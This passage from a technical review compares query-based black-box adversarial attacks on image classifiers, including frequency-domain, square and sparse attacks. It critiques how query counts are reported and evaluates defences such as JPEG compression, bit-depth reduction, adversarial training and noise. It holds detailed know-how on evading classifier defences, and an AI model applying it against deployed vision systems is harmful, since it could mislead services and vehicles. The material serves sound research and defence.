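In this order, the similarity falls at every step. The finding that seemed counterintuitive is then the familiar one that adversarial and original images differ most at high frequencies, relative to what the image contains there. Like the relative changes Wang, Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, this similarity exaggerates the differences at high frequencies, and it doesn't show where the classifier is most sensitive.

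### The wavelet-packet attack

Zhang and colleagues built a score-based attack on their three chosen bands, "aaa", "daa" and "dad". It works like SimBA, except that each query changes $n$ coefficients in a randomly chosen band. The attack becomes more likely to choose bands that have lowered the score more. In tests on CIFAR-10, increasing $n$ reduced the number of queries until $n$ reached about 15, the value they adopted.

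To reduce computation, they apply the transform to a single list of pixel values, with the rows of each colour channel placed end to end. "Low frequency" then means slow variation along a row. A pattern of sharp horizontal stripes changes only once per row, so it falls into the lowest band, although it is a high-frequency pattern in the two-dimensional DCT.

They tested the bands separately and together on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The query averages count only successful attacks.

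| Bands searched | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 95.5% | 182 | 1.79 |
| daa | 63.7% | 263 | 2.20 |
| dad | 82.2% | 219 | 1.94 |
| daa and dad | 90.7% | 264 | 2.42 |
| aaa and dad | 98.7% | 216 | 2.27 |
| all three | 99.5% | 235 | 2.35 |

The lowest band was the best single choice on every measure, even on CIFAR-10, where other evidence suggests low frequencies have little advantage. Adding the other two bands raised the success rate by four percentage points but made the perturbations 31% larger. The combination also contains three times as many coefficients, which alone could raise the success rate. A test with three neighbouring low bands would show whether high frequencies help beyond adding more coefficients.

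On ImageNet, the attack needed fewer queries than SimBA-DCT, but with much larger perturbations. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 98.4% | 560 | 349 | 4.65 |
| Square Attack | 88.6% | 429 | 71 | 13.64 |
| Wavelet-packet attack | 99.2% | 426 | 184 | 12.85 |

A 24% reduction in mean queries does not justify a perturbation 2.8 times as large. If SimBA's trade-off between step size and norm held for perturbations of that size, SimBA-DCT would need only about 70 to 80 queries. This is a long extrapolation, but even a much weaker effect would cancel the reduction. Square Attack, with perturbations of similar size, had a much lower median query count but failed on more images.

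### Does the visibility index measure visibility?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the L2 norm is a poor guide to what people notice, because a concentrated patch is easier to see than a change of equal norm spread over the whole image. They propose the normalized disturbance visibility index (NDV):

$$\mathrm{NDV}=1000\,\frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\|x'-x\|_0+\varepsilon},$$

where $x'$ is the adversarial image, $\|x'-x\|_0$ counts the changed values and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Higher values are meant to indicate a more visible change.

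For a perturbation that alters every value, the index is the L2 norm divided by a constant, about 150 on ImageNet. It therefore adds nothing beyond the L2 norm when comparing SimBA-DCT (0.031) with the wavelet-packet attack (0.086). It does distinguish both from Square Attack (0.155), which leaves many values unchanged.

The index can also fall when a perturbation gets worse. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel value in an ImageNet picture by 0.5, which gives an index of 500. If the attacker also changes every other value by a single brightness step, the L2 norm rises from 0.5 to 1.6, but the index drops to about 0.01, even though the first change is still there. Zhang and colleagues support the index with a few example images rather than viewer ratings. In those images, Square Attack's patches stand out more at an equal L2 norm.

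### LSDAT changes edges instead of frequencies

Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Rank and Sparse Decomposition for Low-Query Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, do without a frequency basis. Their label-only attack, LSDAT, splits an image $X$ into two parts, $X=L+S$. The part $L$ has low rank, meaning that its rows are all mixtures of a few patterns, as in a plain background. The part $S$ is sparse: most of its pixels are zero, and the rest mark edges and other salient details. The decomposition solves

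$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad X=L+S,$$

where $\|L\|_*$, the sum of the singular values of $L$, stands in for its rank, $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $S$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The attacker decomposes the original image and an image of another class to get their sparse parts, $S_o$ and $S_a$. LSDAT then moves step by step from $S_o$ towards $S_a$, scales the change to fit the allowed norm, adds it to the original and sends one query per step. If a few steps don't change the label, it tries another image. LSDAT resembles the directed attack on the largest coefficients, which also weakens the image's own pattern and adds one from another class. But LSDAT's patterns consist of a few pixels, so it can limit the number of changed pixels or the L-infinity norm without converting between pixels and transform coefficients.

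Esmaeili and colleagues compared LSDAT with Bayes Attack, a label-only attack that searches among Fourier patterns. With a limit on the L2 norm and up to 100 guide images per attack, LSDAT used 29% fewer queries on ResNet-50 and 30% fewer on VGG-16, and succeeded on more images. A version that records which guide images worked in earlier attacks raised these savings to 48% and 57%, but the extra savings don't help someone who attacks a single image.

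LSDAT succeeded on 384 of 500 test images with an L2 limit of 20. One guide image, a photograph with keys on a dark background, accounted for 47% of the successes, at an average of 3.3 queries each. The limit was well above the 12.27 that Guo and colleagues allowed in their label-only attack.

The theoretical argument for LSDAT is weaker than these results. It assumes a locally linear boundary and favours a direction that is sparse, points towards the other image and ends close to it. With a heavy enough penalty on dense changes, the low-rank parts drop out and only $S_a-S_o$ remains. Because the penalty rules out smooth changes in advance, the argument doesn't show that the classifier is less sensitive to them. Running the same walk between the low-rank parts $L_o$ and $L_a$, at equal L2 norms, would test that directly.

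### Overcomplete transforms

All the transforms used in these attacks describe an image with about as many coefficients as it has pixel values. An overcomplete transform, or frame, uses more patterns than it needs to describe the image, and the patterns overlap. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses Gabor frames, whose patterns are smooth windows shifted to different positions and multiplied by waves of different frequencies.

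Their attack is white-box and uses gradients rather than queries, though they also tested it as a transfer attack. In place of the usual norm limit, it requires $\delta^{T}M\delta\le\varepsilon^2$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and the matrix $M$ comes from the frame, with less weight on patterns that overlap heavily with others. The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid, so they can be larger in some directions than in others.

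On ordinary ImageNet networks, an average of 74.5% of the attacks transferred to another network, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks, and 32.8% for an attack that uses Fourier patterns. On networks with defences, the rates were 63.4%, 30.9% and 32.1%.

The comparison gives each attack a set of allowed perturbations with the same volume, but the perturbations can still differ in size. In two dimensions, an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 0.1 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, but it allows a change ten times as long. In 150,528 dimensions, the difference can be far greater. Part of the higher transfer rate may therefore come from larger perturbations.

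The frame also contains fewer frequencies than the general description suggests. With the settings Kouni and colleagues report, each window appears in only two versions along each side of the image, one without a wave and one with the fastest possible alternation. This makes it hard to treat their results as evidence for any particular range of frequencies.

Such a frame would give a query-based attack new patterns to try, but the attack would lose some of the advantages of an orthonormal basis. At the reported settings, the frame has about 602,000 patterns for an ImageNet picture, four times the number of pixel values. SimBA's guarantee that the perturbation's norm stays below $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps would also no longer hold, because changes along overlapping patterns can add up in the same direction.

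## How do these attacks compare with attacks that change pixels directly?

In an experiment by Li and colleagues on a ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT needed an average of 604 queries per image when only successful attacks were counted, and 779 when failures were included. Many published comparisons between coefficient attacks and pixel attacks depend on choices such as whether to include failures in the average.

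### What does a query count include?

Suppose an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of the images after $q$ queries on average, and spends its whole budget of $B$ queries on each of the others. Its average over all images is then

$$p\,q+(1-p)B .$$

SimBA-DCT succeeded on 87% of the images with a budget of 2,000 queries. Successful attacks used 604 queries on average, so if failed attacks used the full budget, the average over all images would be $0.87\times604+0.13\times2000\approx785$. The reported 779 would mean that failed attacks used about 1,950 queries each. The failed attacks' contribution grows with the budget, so the same attack would average 1,825 queries if the budget were 10,000 and brought no further successes.

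Averaging queries over successful attacks alone can rank two methods in the wrong order. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05 on VGG-16, Li and colleagues report that successful attacks took an average of 238 queries for Bandits-TD and 337 for their own PPBA. But Bandits-TD succeeded on 87.7% of the images and PPBA on 98.2%, so the Bandits-TD average leaves out more of the hard images. Over all images, Bandits-TD averaged 454 queries and PPBA 367.

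An attacker who pays for every query cares about the number of queries per adversarial image, which is the average number of queries over all images divided by the success rate $p$. For SimBA-DCT this is about 900. *BlackboxBench* also divides the average number of queries by the success rate, to measure how hard a classifier is to attack, but the result equals the number of queries per adversarial image only if the average includes failed attacks.

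Label-only attacks have a further problem, because they can keep shrinking the perturbation for as long as the attacker likes. The published figures for the low-frequency boundary attack (LF-BA) on ResNet-50 therefore differ by a factor of more than 25:

| When counting stops | Queries | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| An image reaches a mean squared error of 0.001 | 1,128 (median) | 12.27 |
| The average norm matches that of a rival attack | 2,926 (mean) | 6.98 |
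| The budget runs out | 30,000 | 6.34 |

The first two rows come from the paper in which Guo and colleagues introduced LF-BA. The last comes from the SimBA paper, also by Guo and colleagues, which lists 30,000 queries for LF-BA and 1,283 for SimBA-DCT. These counts are not directly comparable, because SimBA-DCT stops at its first success, whereas LF-BA apparently ran until it had used its whole query budget, and most of those queries reduced the norm by only another 9%. SimBA-DCT also reads confidence scores, which LF-BA does not.

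Published figures for the same attack sometimes disagree for no obvious reason. The SimBA paper reports that Bandits-TD needed an average of 5,251 queries and succeeded 80.5% of the time on ResNet-50, with perturbations limited to a norm of 5. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, ran Bandits with the same limit and architecture and found an average of 939 queries and a success rate of 93.2%. They had fixed an error in the Bandits code, which selected images to attack by running the network on them without the usual rescaling of pixel values. But the original Bandits paper reported an average of 993 queries even with the error. The SimBA paper's claim to need three to four times fewer queries than Bandits-TD therefore depends on an unusually high query count for Bandits-TD.

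### How do Bandits-TD and Square Attack search?

Bandits-TD keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In each round it makes two versions of the estimate, one with a random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted. It sends one query for each and uses the difference in loss to correct the estimate. It then moves the image a small step in the estimated direction. The "T" stands for a prior over time, the assumption that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. The "D" stands for a prior over the data, the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, so the attack gives all the pixels in a square tile the same value.

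Square Attack makes no gradient estimate. It changes one randomly placed square at a time and keeps the change if the margin loss falls. Under an L-infinity limit $\epsilon$, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a random square. For each colour channel, move the whole square to either $\epsilon$ above or $\epsilon$ below the original.
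3. Send one query and keep the new square if the loss has fallen.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the attack goes on.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, so they are 50 pixels wide on a 224×224 image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, they shrink to 18 pixels after 200 queries and to 13 after 1,000.

Under an L2 limit, every change uses up some of the allowed norm, so the attack can't change one part of the image independently of the rest. Each step therefore picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed norm to strengthen the perturbation in the other. The pattern added to the second window has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the window's edges. Apart from the effect of clipping, the perturbation's norm stays exactly at the limit throughout the attack.

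SimBA, by contrast, starts from zero and can't take back a step that later turns out to be a poor one.

### Tiles and squares are smooth too

A large uniform square varies slowly across most of the image, so it is mainly a low-frequency pattern. The table gives the share of a pattern's squared length that lies in the low-frequency corner of the DCT at $r=1/8$, which holds 1/64 of the coefficients. The shares are calculated averages over random values or positions on a 224-pixel image.

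| Pattern | Share in the low-frequency corner |
|---|---|
| Independent noise in every pixel | 1.6% |
| Random vertical stripes, 1 pixel wide | 12.5% |
| Random tiles of 4 by 4 pixels | 22% |
| One square of 6 by 6 pixels | 42% |
| One square of 18 by 18 pixels | 82% |
| One square of 50 by 50 pixels | 94% |
| Low-frequency DCT noise | 100% |

Bandits-TD and Square Attack both search in pixel space, but most of the perturbations they try are far smoother than pixel noise, so they differ from DCT attacks only in degree. Bandits-TD, for example, uses 50 tiles along each side of the image, which makes each tile slightly larger than 4 by 4 pixels.

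This also explains why, in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the DCT helped NES, which had used unsmoothed pixel noise, far more than it helped Bandits-TD, which already used tiled noise.

Among label-only attacks, QEBA's smooth noise likewise worked much better than the pixel noise in HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA). RayS already uses smooth perturbations at first, because its starting signs are all positive, which matches the pattern of the lowest DCT coefficient, and its first sign flips cover large blocks.

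Squares are effective for reasons besides smoothness. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the region that each step changes and the signs of the changes within it. Every version started from stripes, used an L-infinity limit of 0.05, and succeeded against a ResNet-50 on all images.

| Region changed in one step | Signs within the region | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent | 401 | 48 |
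| Scattered pixels | one per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the changed pixels into a square reduced the mean number of queries by a factor of 2.6, even when the square contained random noise. Giving each colour channel a single value across the square reduced it by another factor of 2.1. The first change makes the pattern local, but only the second makes it smooth. A wavelet can be both local and smooth, whereas a DCT wave is never local.

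Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to the first layer of a convolutional network, which applies small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, at every position in the image. A change can affect a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole window. With 100 pixels to change, a 10 by 10 square completely covers 64 such windows, a 5 by 20 rectangle covers 54, and a single row covers none. In their experiments, attacks using rectangles of varying proportions needed 93 queries on average, compared with 73 for squares. The argument concerns only the largest possible change in the first layer and doesn't show that this change will lower the loss.

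Their argument for uniform colour is close to the one for low frequencies. If the gradient has the same sign and about the same size throughout a block of $h$ by $h$ pixels, a uniform change adds up all $h^2$ contributions. With random signs, most contributions cancel, and the total is typically only about $h$ times a single contribution. The argument assumes that gradients are roughly constant over small areas. Liu and colleagues' measurements for DPAttack are evidence against this assumption for convolutional networks, since the strongest gradient components formed patches only about one pixel long. A large square can still benefit from a weak average trend underlying this fine variation.

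Uniform squares can also miss high-frequency patterns, as low-frequency noise does. A square with an even side length has zero inner product with a chessboard pattern, because the light and dark pixels cancel exactly. Andriushchenko and colleagues use a direction of this kind to show why their convergence proof doesn't cover the attack they recommend. (The exponent $kl$ in their formula for the pattern must be a mistake for $k+l$.) The proof covers the version with independent signs, which needs about twice as many queries.

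The stripes' success is harder to explain in terms of low frequencies. The stripes are as fine as possible from left to right, yet starting from them instead of from random noise reduced the median number of queries from 26 to 11. On a VGG-16 network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the attacked images. An effective perturbation therefore doesn't have to vary smoothly in both directions, at least under this fairly loose limit.

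### Results under matched conditions

A fair comparison needs the same classifier, norm limit, query budget and feedback. The table below contains only attacks that use confidence scores. The L2 results all come from one paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, and the L-infinity results all come from one by Li and colleagues. In the last column, a failed attack counts as using the full query budget. For the L2 results, this column is calculated with the formula for the average over all images.

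| Test | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L2 limit 5** | | | | |
| ResNet-50, untargeted, budget 10,000 | SimBA-DCT | 87.3% | 582 | 1,778 |
| | Bandits | 93.2% | 939 | 1,555 |
| | Square Attack | 99.3% | 616 | 682 |
| Inception v3, untargeted, budget 10,000 | SimBA-DCT | 64.5% | 651 | 3,970 |
| | Bandits | 90.2% | 1,486 | 2,320 |
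| | Square Attack | 92.9% | 1,100 | 1,732 |
| Inception v3, targeted, budget 60,000 | SimBA-DCT | 74.5% | 30,576 | 38,100 |
| | Bandits | 75.5% | 20,489 | 30,200 |
| | Square Attack | 66.5% | 19,794 | 33,300 |
| **L-infinity limit 0.05** | | | | |
| ResNet-50, untargeted, budget 2,000 | SimBA-DCT | 88.4% | 646 | 797 |
| | PPBA | 96.6% | 427 | 481 |
| | Bandits-TD | 84.9% | 409 | 648 |
| Inception v3, untargeted, budget 2,000 | SimBA-DCT | 64.2% | 747 | 1,190 |
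| | PPBA | 67.9% | 566 | 1,026 |
| | Bandits-TD | 59.9% | 592 | 1,162 |
| **Few-pixel limit** | DCT attacks | cannot meet the limit | – | – |

In the untargeted L2 tests, Square Attack succeeded most often. On ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT's successful attacks used slightly fewer queries on average, but Square Attack's average includes many hard images on which SimBA-DCT failed. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compared the attacks on the images where all three succeeded. On those images, Square Attack needed a mean of 287 queries on ResNet-50 (median 116), while SimBA-DCT needed 563 (median 446). On Inception v3, the means were 352 for Square Attack and 647 for SimBA-DCT.

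SimBA-DCT's failures come from the norm limit, not from a shortage of queries. With its usual step of 0.2, the perturbation reaches a norm of 5 after 625 accepted steps, or roughly 1,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted any larger perturbation as a failure. Their success rate of 87.3% with 10,000 queries is almost the same as the 87.0% that Li and colleagues found with 2,000. An attacker could therefore stop after the first 1,000 queries, so the last column overstates how many SimBA-DCT needs.

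The shared limit also favours Square Attack because it uses the full norm of 5 from its first query, while SimBA-DCT usually succeeds with less. Its average of 563 queries corresponds to at most about 375 accepted steps, or a norm of 3.9. SimBA-DCT's trade-off between queries and norm suggests that if it took larger steps and used the full norm, it would need about 340 queries or fewer, not far from Square Attack's 287. Larger steps would also take more images past the limit, unless the attack brought each candidate back within it, as Lord and colleagues do. Square Attack's lead in success rate is therefore better established than its lead in speed.

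The targeted test gives a different ranking. Square Attack averaged the fewest queries on the images where it succeeded, but it failed on a third of the images, and Bandits was the best over all images. With only 200 images, the eight-percentage-point difference in success rate between SimBA-DCT and Square Attack could be due to chance.

SimBA-DCT's 30,576 queries in that test partly reflect its settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose a step of 0.03 after trying several values. At that size, the attack needs nearly 28,000 accepted steps to reach a norm of 5. If the starting set held 38 by 38 frequencies in each colour channel, as their settings suggest, changing every coefficient in the set would produce a norm of only 2. The attack would then have had to move on to higher frequencies, losing much of the benefit of the DCT.

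Li and colleagues did not test Square Attack, but results from the two papers can be compared. With the same L-infinity limit on a ResNet-50, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries and had no failures among its 1,000 images. A budget of 2,000 queries could not raise that average, and PPBA averaged 481. By the same reasoning, Square Attack would average at most 626 queries under the L2 limit, compared with 668 for PPBA and 779 for SimBA-DCT. The two groups chose their images separately, but this probably matters little, because *BlackboxBench* repeated its attacks on five random sets of 1,000 images, with one image per class, and found only small differences in the averages. Square Attack thus has a very large advantage over PPBA under the L-infinity limit and a small one under the L2 limit.

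More recent coefficient attacks compare better with pixel attacks. GSBA-K, which uses low-frequency noise, roughly matched Square Attack in short untargeted attacks and clearly beat it in targeted ones. Among label-only attacks, DPAttack needed fewer queries than RayS on ResNet-50. GSBA-K and DPAttack also changed the search strategy, so these results don't isolate the effect of changing coefficients.

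*BlackboxBench* is the broadest comparison, with 29 query-based attacks in a common code base. It tested targeted and untargeted attacks with L2 and L-infinity limits on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Among random-search methods, Square Attack was the best score-based attack and RayS was the best label-only attack. In untargeted label-only attacks with an L-infinity limit, random search generally needed fewer queries than estimating the gradient. The best methods overall were MCG for scores and CISA for labels, but both use a substitute network, so they need more than query access.

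These rankings provide little evidence about whether changing frequencies helps, because *BlackboxBench* groups attacks by search strategy, not by the patterns they change. It also tested most attacks under both norms, including attacks designed for only one. Its newest attacks are from 2023, so it does not include the later GSBA-K and DPAttack.

### Why does the choice of norm matter so much?

An L2 limit suits DCT coefficients well because the transform preserves the L2 norm. Changing a few hundred coefficients is enough for an attack to succeed, and each change is spread thinly over a whole colour channel.

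Cosine waves are poorly suited to an L-infinity limit. An attacker uses the limit fully only by changing every pixel value by the maximum amount, and a cosine wave reaches its maximum at only a few points. In one 224 by 224 channel, a wave with peaks of 0.05 has an L2 norm of about 7.9 if it varies in only one direction and 5.6 if it varies in both, while a change of 0.05 at every pixel has a norm of 11.2. Sums of many random waves use even less of the limit, because their highest peaks are three or four times their typical value. If those peaks must stay within 0.05, the L2 norm over all three channels is only about 5 or 6 out of a possible 19.

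An attacker can clip the peaks, as the low-frequency version of NES does, or keep only the sign of the pattern at each pixel, as DPAttack does. Both methods add some high frequencies back to the perturbation. Square Attack avoids the problem because its squares are smooth inside and use the full limit at every pixel.

Part of the apparent ease of L-infinity attacks comes simply from larger perturbations. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 with a stricter L-infinity limit of 4/255, which allows an L2 norm of up to about 6.1. The results were then close to those for an L2 limit of 5:

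| Limit for Square Attack | Largest possible L2 norm | Mean queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.05 | 19.4 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | 6.1 | 652 | 213 | 0.3% |
| L2 5 | 5.0 | 616 | 170 | 0.7% |

The nearly ninefold advantage in mean queries disappears when the perturbations have a similar L2 norm. Comparing Square Attack's 73 queries with the several hundred for SimBA-DCT under an L2 limit may also mislead for this reason.

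DCT attacks cannot be used when the attacker may change only a few pixels, because changing a single coefficient alters nearly every pixel. Pixel SimBA changes about 400 of the image's 150,528 values in a typical successful attack. Guo and colleagues describe it as trying to change as few pixels as possible, although it has no fixed limit on their number. Restricting a DCT pattern to a few pixels afterwards would not help, because changes to isolated pixels are no longer smooth.

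Sparse-RS, a later attack by some of the researchers behind Square Attack, is designed for this limit. It sets in advance how many pixels it will change, replaces some of the chosen pixels and their colours at random, and keeps the changes that lower the loss. GreedyPixel (2025) also works pixel by pixel, but unlike attacks that rely on queries alone, it uses a substitute network to decide which pixels to try first.

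### Are coefficient changes harder to see?

The best evidence from human viewers is the survey for *How stealthy is stealthy?*, in which participants found images from the DCT version of SimBA much less visibly altered than those from the pixel version. How each version distributes its changes helps explain this. SimBA-DCT's changes have an average norm of 3.06 on ResNet-50, which means a typical pixel value moves by about two of the 255 brightness steps. Pixel SimBA changes fewer than 1% of the values but moves each of them by 51 steps.

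But the survey compares faint changes spread over the whole image with strong, isolated dots, so it doesn't show that low frequencies are hard to see. A fairer test of frequency would compare low-frequency noise with fine noise of the same norm, both spread over every pixel. The fine noise would have an advantage in that test, because people are most sensitive to patterns that repeat about two to five times per degree of the visual field and much less sensitive to very fine ones. On an ordinary monitor at arm's length, a 224-pixel image is between five and six degrees wide. At that size, the waves kept at $r=1/8$ repeat up to about 2.4 times per degree, at the edge of the most visible range, while the finest waves repeat about 20 times per degree.

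Viewers notice errors in fine detail less, so the JPEG standard's example settings for brightness round the highest-frequency coefficients several times more coarsely than the lowest ones. An attacker who wants to remain unnoticed could therefore make larger changes at high frequencies, but ImageNet classifiers usually react less to changes there.

The just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a viewer can detect, is a better limit than a single norm for the whole image because it varies with frequency, brightness and surrounding texture. With the DCT, SimBA could use a separate threshold for each coefficient and take larger steps where the threshold is higher. Adding up the squared steps would still give a bound on the perturbation's norm. The number of queries the attack would need depends on how closely the classifier's sensitive frequencies match the viewer's.

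Visibility also depends on the limits that researchers choose. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that all the attacks they tested produce visible changes at an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the limit used for Square Attack's 73-query result. They describe Square Attack's changes as imperceptible at 4/255, where it needed nine times as many queries on average. They show sample images but report no viewer ratings, and the researchers who ran these matched tests did not ask viewers to compare Square Attack with a DCT attack at equal norm.

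## Do the attacks work on defended models and deployed services?

Nearly all the query counts so far come from undefended networks that classify each image exactly as sent, give precise answers and accept any number of queries. A provider can change all these conditions by filtering images, training the network differently, adding noise, giving coarser answers or blocking suspicious customers.

Researchers often test a defence by making adversarial images on an undefended network and checking how the defended one classifies them. This is a weak test of resistance to query-based attacks, which send every query through the defence and so keep only changes that still work with the defence in place.

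### What do JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction remove?

A provider can compress each image as a JPEG before classifying it. JPEG applies the DCT to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step. At quality 75, the JPEG standard's example table for brightness gives a step of 8 for the constant pattern, about 6 for the lowest nonzero frequencies and 50 for the highest frequency.

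In a smooth part of a photograph, the finest coefficient is close to zero, so JPEG removes any change smaller than 25. A change of that size typically alters each of the block's 64 pixels by about three brightness steps. A slow wave survives at about an eighth of that strength. Attackers' perturbations at $r=1/8$ vary even more slowly, so they mostly shift the average brightness of whole blocks, which JPEG at this quality stores to within half a brightness step.

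Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Three bits give eight levels, about 36 brightness steps apart. This method also preserves gradual changes across the image better than rapid ones, even though it treats every pixel separately and isn't a frequency filter. If a perturbation raises a pixel by 8 steps, the rounded value usually stays the same, but a little over a fifth of the time it jumps by a whole level. If the original values are spread evenly between the levels, the average change over many pixels is still 8 steps, and the jumps add random grain of about 15 steps per pixel.

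This grain is spread over all frequencies, as is fine noise of 8 steps per pixel, so the grain masks the noise. A low-frequency perturbation of the same norm is confined to 1/64 of the coefficients, where its average squared coefficient is about 18 times that of the grain. But in flat areas whose brightness is far from the next level, even a low-frequency change can vanish completely.

### The boundary attack behind a filter

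Guo and colleagues tested the pixel version of the boundary attack and its low-frequency version, LF-BA, against two defences, JPEG compression at quality 75 and 3-bit rounding. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that the network still classified correctly after the transformation. The pixel version made no progress against either defence. LF-BA reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, and the attacker did not need to know which defence was in use.

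The defences still made the attack much more expensive. On the undefended network, LF-BA reached this error after a median of 1,128 queries. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because this one is a median over images and the other is the number of queries at which the average error reached the limit. At Google's 2019 price, the attack would cost $1.69 per image without the defences and $45 with them. The attack also failed on some images, and Guo and colleagues show one on which both versions failed.

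Fine noise may not be the only reason the pixel version fails. In the SimBA paper, Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to these transformations quantising the decision boundary, so that the label changes in jumps as the image changes. This affects small steps most. LF-BA's noise has a fixed length of 20% of the current distance, so at a distance of 12.27 it changes a typical pixel value by 1.6 brightness steps. The pixel version can succeed only with much weaker noise. If the noise were a tenth as strong as LF-BA's, 3-bit rounding would leave more than 99% of the pixel values unchanged, and the label would reveal almost nothing about the direction tested. Running the pixel version with LF-BA's step size would help to separate the two explanations.

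Sharma and colleagues tested more elaborate filters from a 2017 competition. The four best entries put a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, random geometric distortions or median smoothing in front of an adversarially trained network. Low-frequency perturbations made on the network without a filter worked almost as well through these filters, and the winning denoiser did not reduce their success. A gradient-based attack made the images in advance, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, at which Sharma and colleagues found low-frequency changes perceptible. The results support the idea that filters fail to remove low-frequency changes, but they do not show how many queries a black-box attack would need.

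Filters also add delay and can make a model less accurate. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences on a stop-sign detector and on a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Simple image processing took about 20 milliseconds per frame. On frames with weak random noise, the unfiltered distance estimates for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away were wrong by only 0.14 metres on average. Bit-depth reduction made the estimates 2.57 metres too short, and median blurring made them 1.89 metres too short.

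### Adversarial training

The effect of adversarial training on a query-based attack depends on which frequencies the training protects. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from images mostly along high frequencies, which could increase the advantage of low-frequency attacks over pixel attacks.

Suppose that 40% of the gradient's squared length lies in the low-frequency corner at $r=1/8$, as in the earlier estimate, and that training halves every slope outside the corner but none inside it. The corner's share rises to

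$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.6/4}\approx0.73 .$$

Restricting the search to the low-frequency corner would then multiply the squared alignment by about 47 instead of 26. The training would make a pixel attack harder, but it would not change the slopes that a low-frequency attack uses.

Real networks seem to behave somewhat like this. Sharma and colleagues used gradient-based attacks and found that adversarially trained ImageNet models were roughly as vulnerable as undefended ones to low-frequency perturbations, but much more resistant to perturbations with no frequency restriction.

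Attacks that rely on queries provide less evidence. Within 500 queries, DPAttack succeeded on far fewer images against an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 than against a vision transformer. Adversarial training probably accounts for much of this difference, but the architectures also differ.

A provider could also train on low-frequency perturbations. Maiya and colleagues trained 64 networks per dataset, each on attacks at a single frequency of JPEG's 8 by 8 blocks. The networks generally resisted white-box attacks at the frequency they were trained on, even when it was low. Training on middle or high frequencies protected against attacks across a fairly broad range of frequencies, wider than the range protected by training on low ones.

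Maiya and colleagues then combined the two halves of the spectrum in the training attack:

$$\delta=\lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{\text{low}})+(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{\text{high}}),$$

where $g_{\text{low}}$ and $g_{\text{high}}$ are the low- and high-frequency parts of the gradient, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the low part. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a larger $\lambda$ generally made the network more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. At $\lambda=0.9$, robustness on ImageNet fell steeply, which Maiya and colleagues attribute to neglect of the middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10, robustness first rose and then fell steeply.

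Low-frequency training is therefore possible, but it lowers accuracy, and too much of it leaves the model vulnerable at other frequencies. Maiya and colleagues used only white-box attacks, so their results don't show how many more queries LF-BA or SimBA-DCT would need. The low half of the spectrum they used is also much wider than the low-frequency corner these attacks usually search.

Adversarial training adds no computing time when the network is in use, but it can cause new errors. In the driving study, Chen and colleagues trained the distance network on a mixture of attacks. Under a strong white-box attack, its average error for vehicles within 20 metres fell from 34.45 to 5.84 metres. But when the image contained only random noise, the network now underestimated the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 metres away by about 43 metres.

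### Random noise

A provider can add noise to the image before classifying it, or to the scores afterwards. Score-based attacks are sensitive to this because they compare scores that often differ very little. Suppose a useful change lowers the score by $a$, and each answer contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker sees a fall with probability

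$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a fall of 0.003, the probability is 76% when $\sigma=0.003$ and only 53% when $\sigma=0.03$. With the stronger noise, the attacker would have to average about 800 answers for each image to be right 98% of the time. A provider can prevent even this by computing the noise from the image itself, so that a repeated query always gets the same answer.

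SimBA is also weak because it compares each new score with the one from the last accepted step. If noise makes a score unusually low, SimBA compares all later scores with it and rejects many useful changes.

Adding noise to the image should hinder low-frequency attacks less than pixel attacks, because low-frequency steps change the score more. Under the linear approximation used earlier, with noise of 0.01 per pixel value and SimBA's usual step of 0.2, the attacker sees the correct sign of the score change 51% of the time for a typical pixel step and 57% for a typical low-frequency step. If the provider adds noise of the same norm only to the low-frequency corner, the low-frequency figure also drops to 51%. But ResNet-50 is especially sensitive to low-frequency noise, so this defence would also reduce accuracy more.

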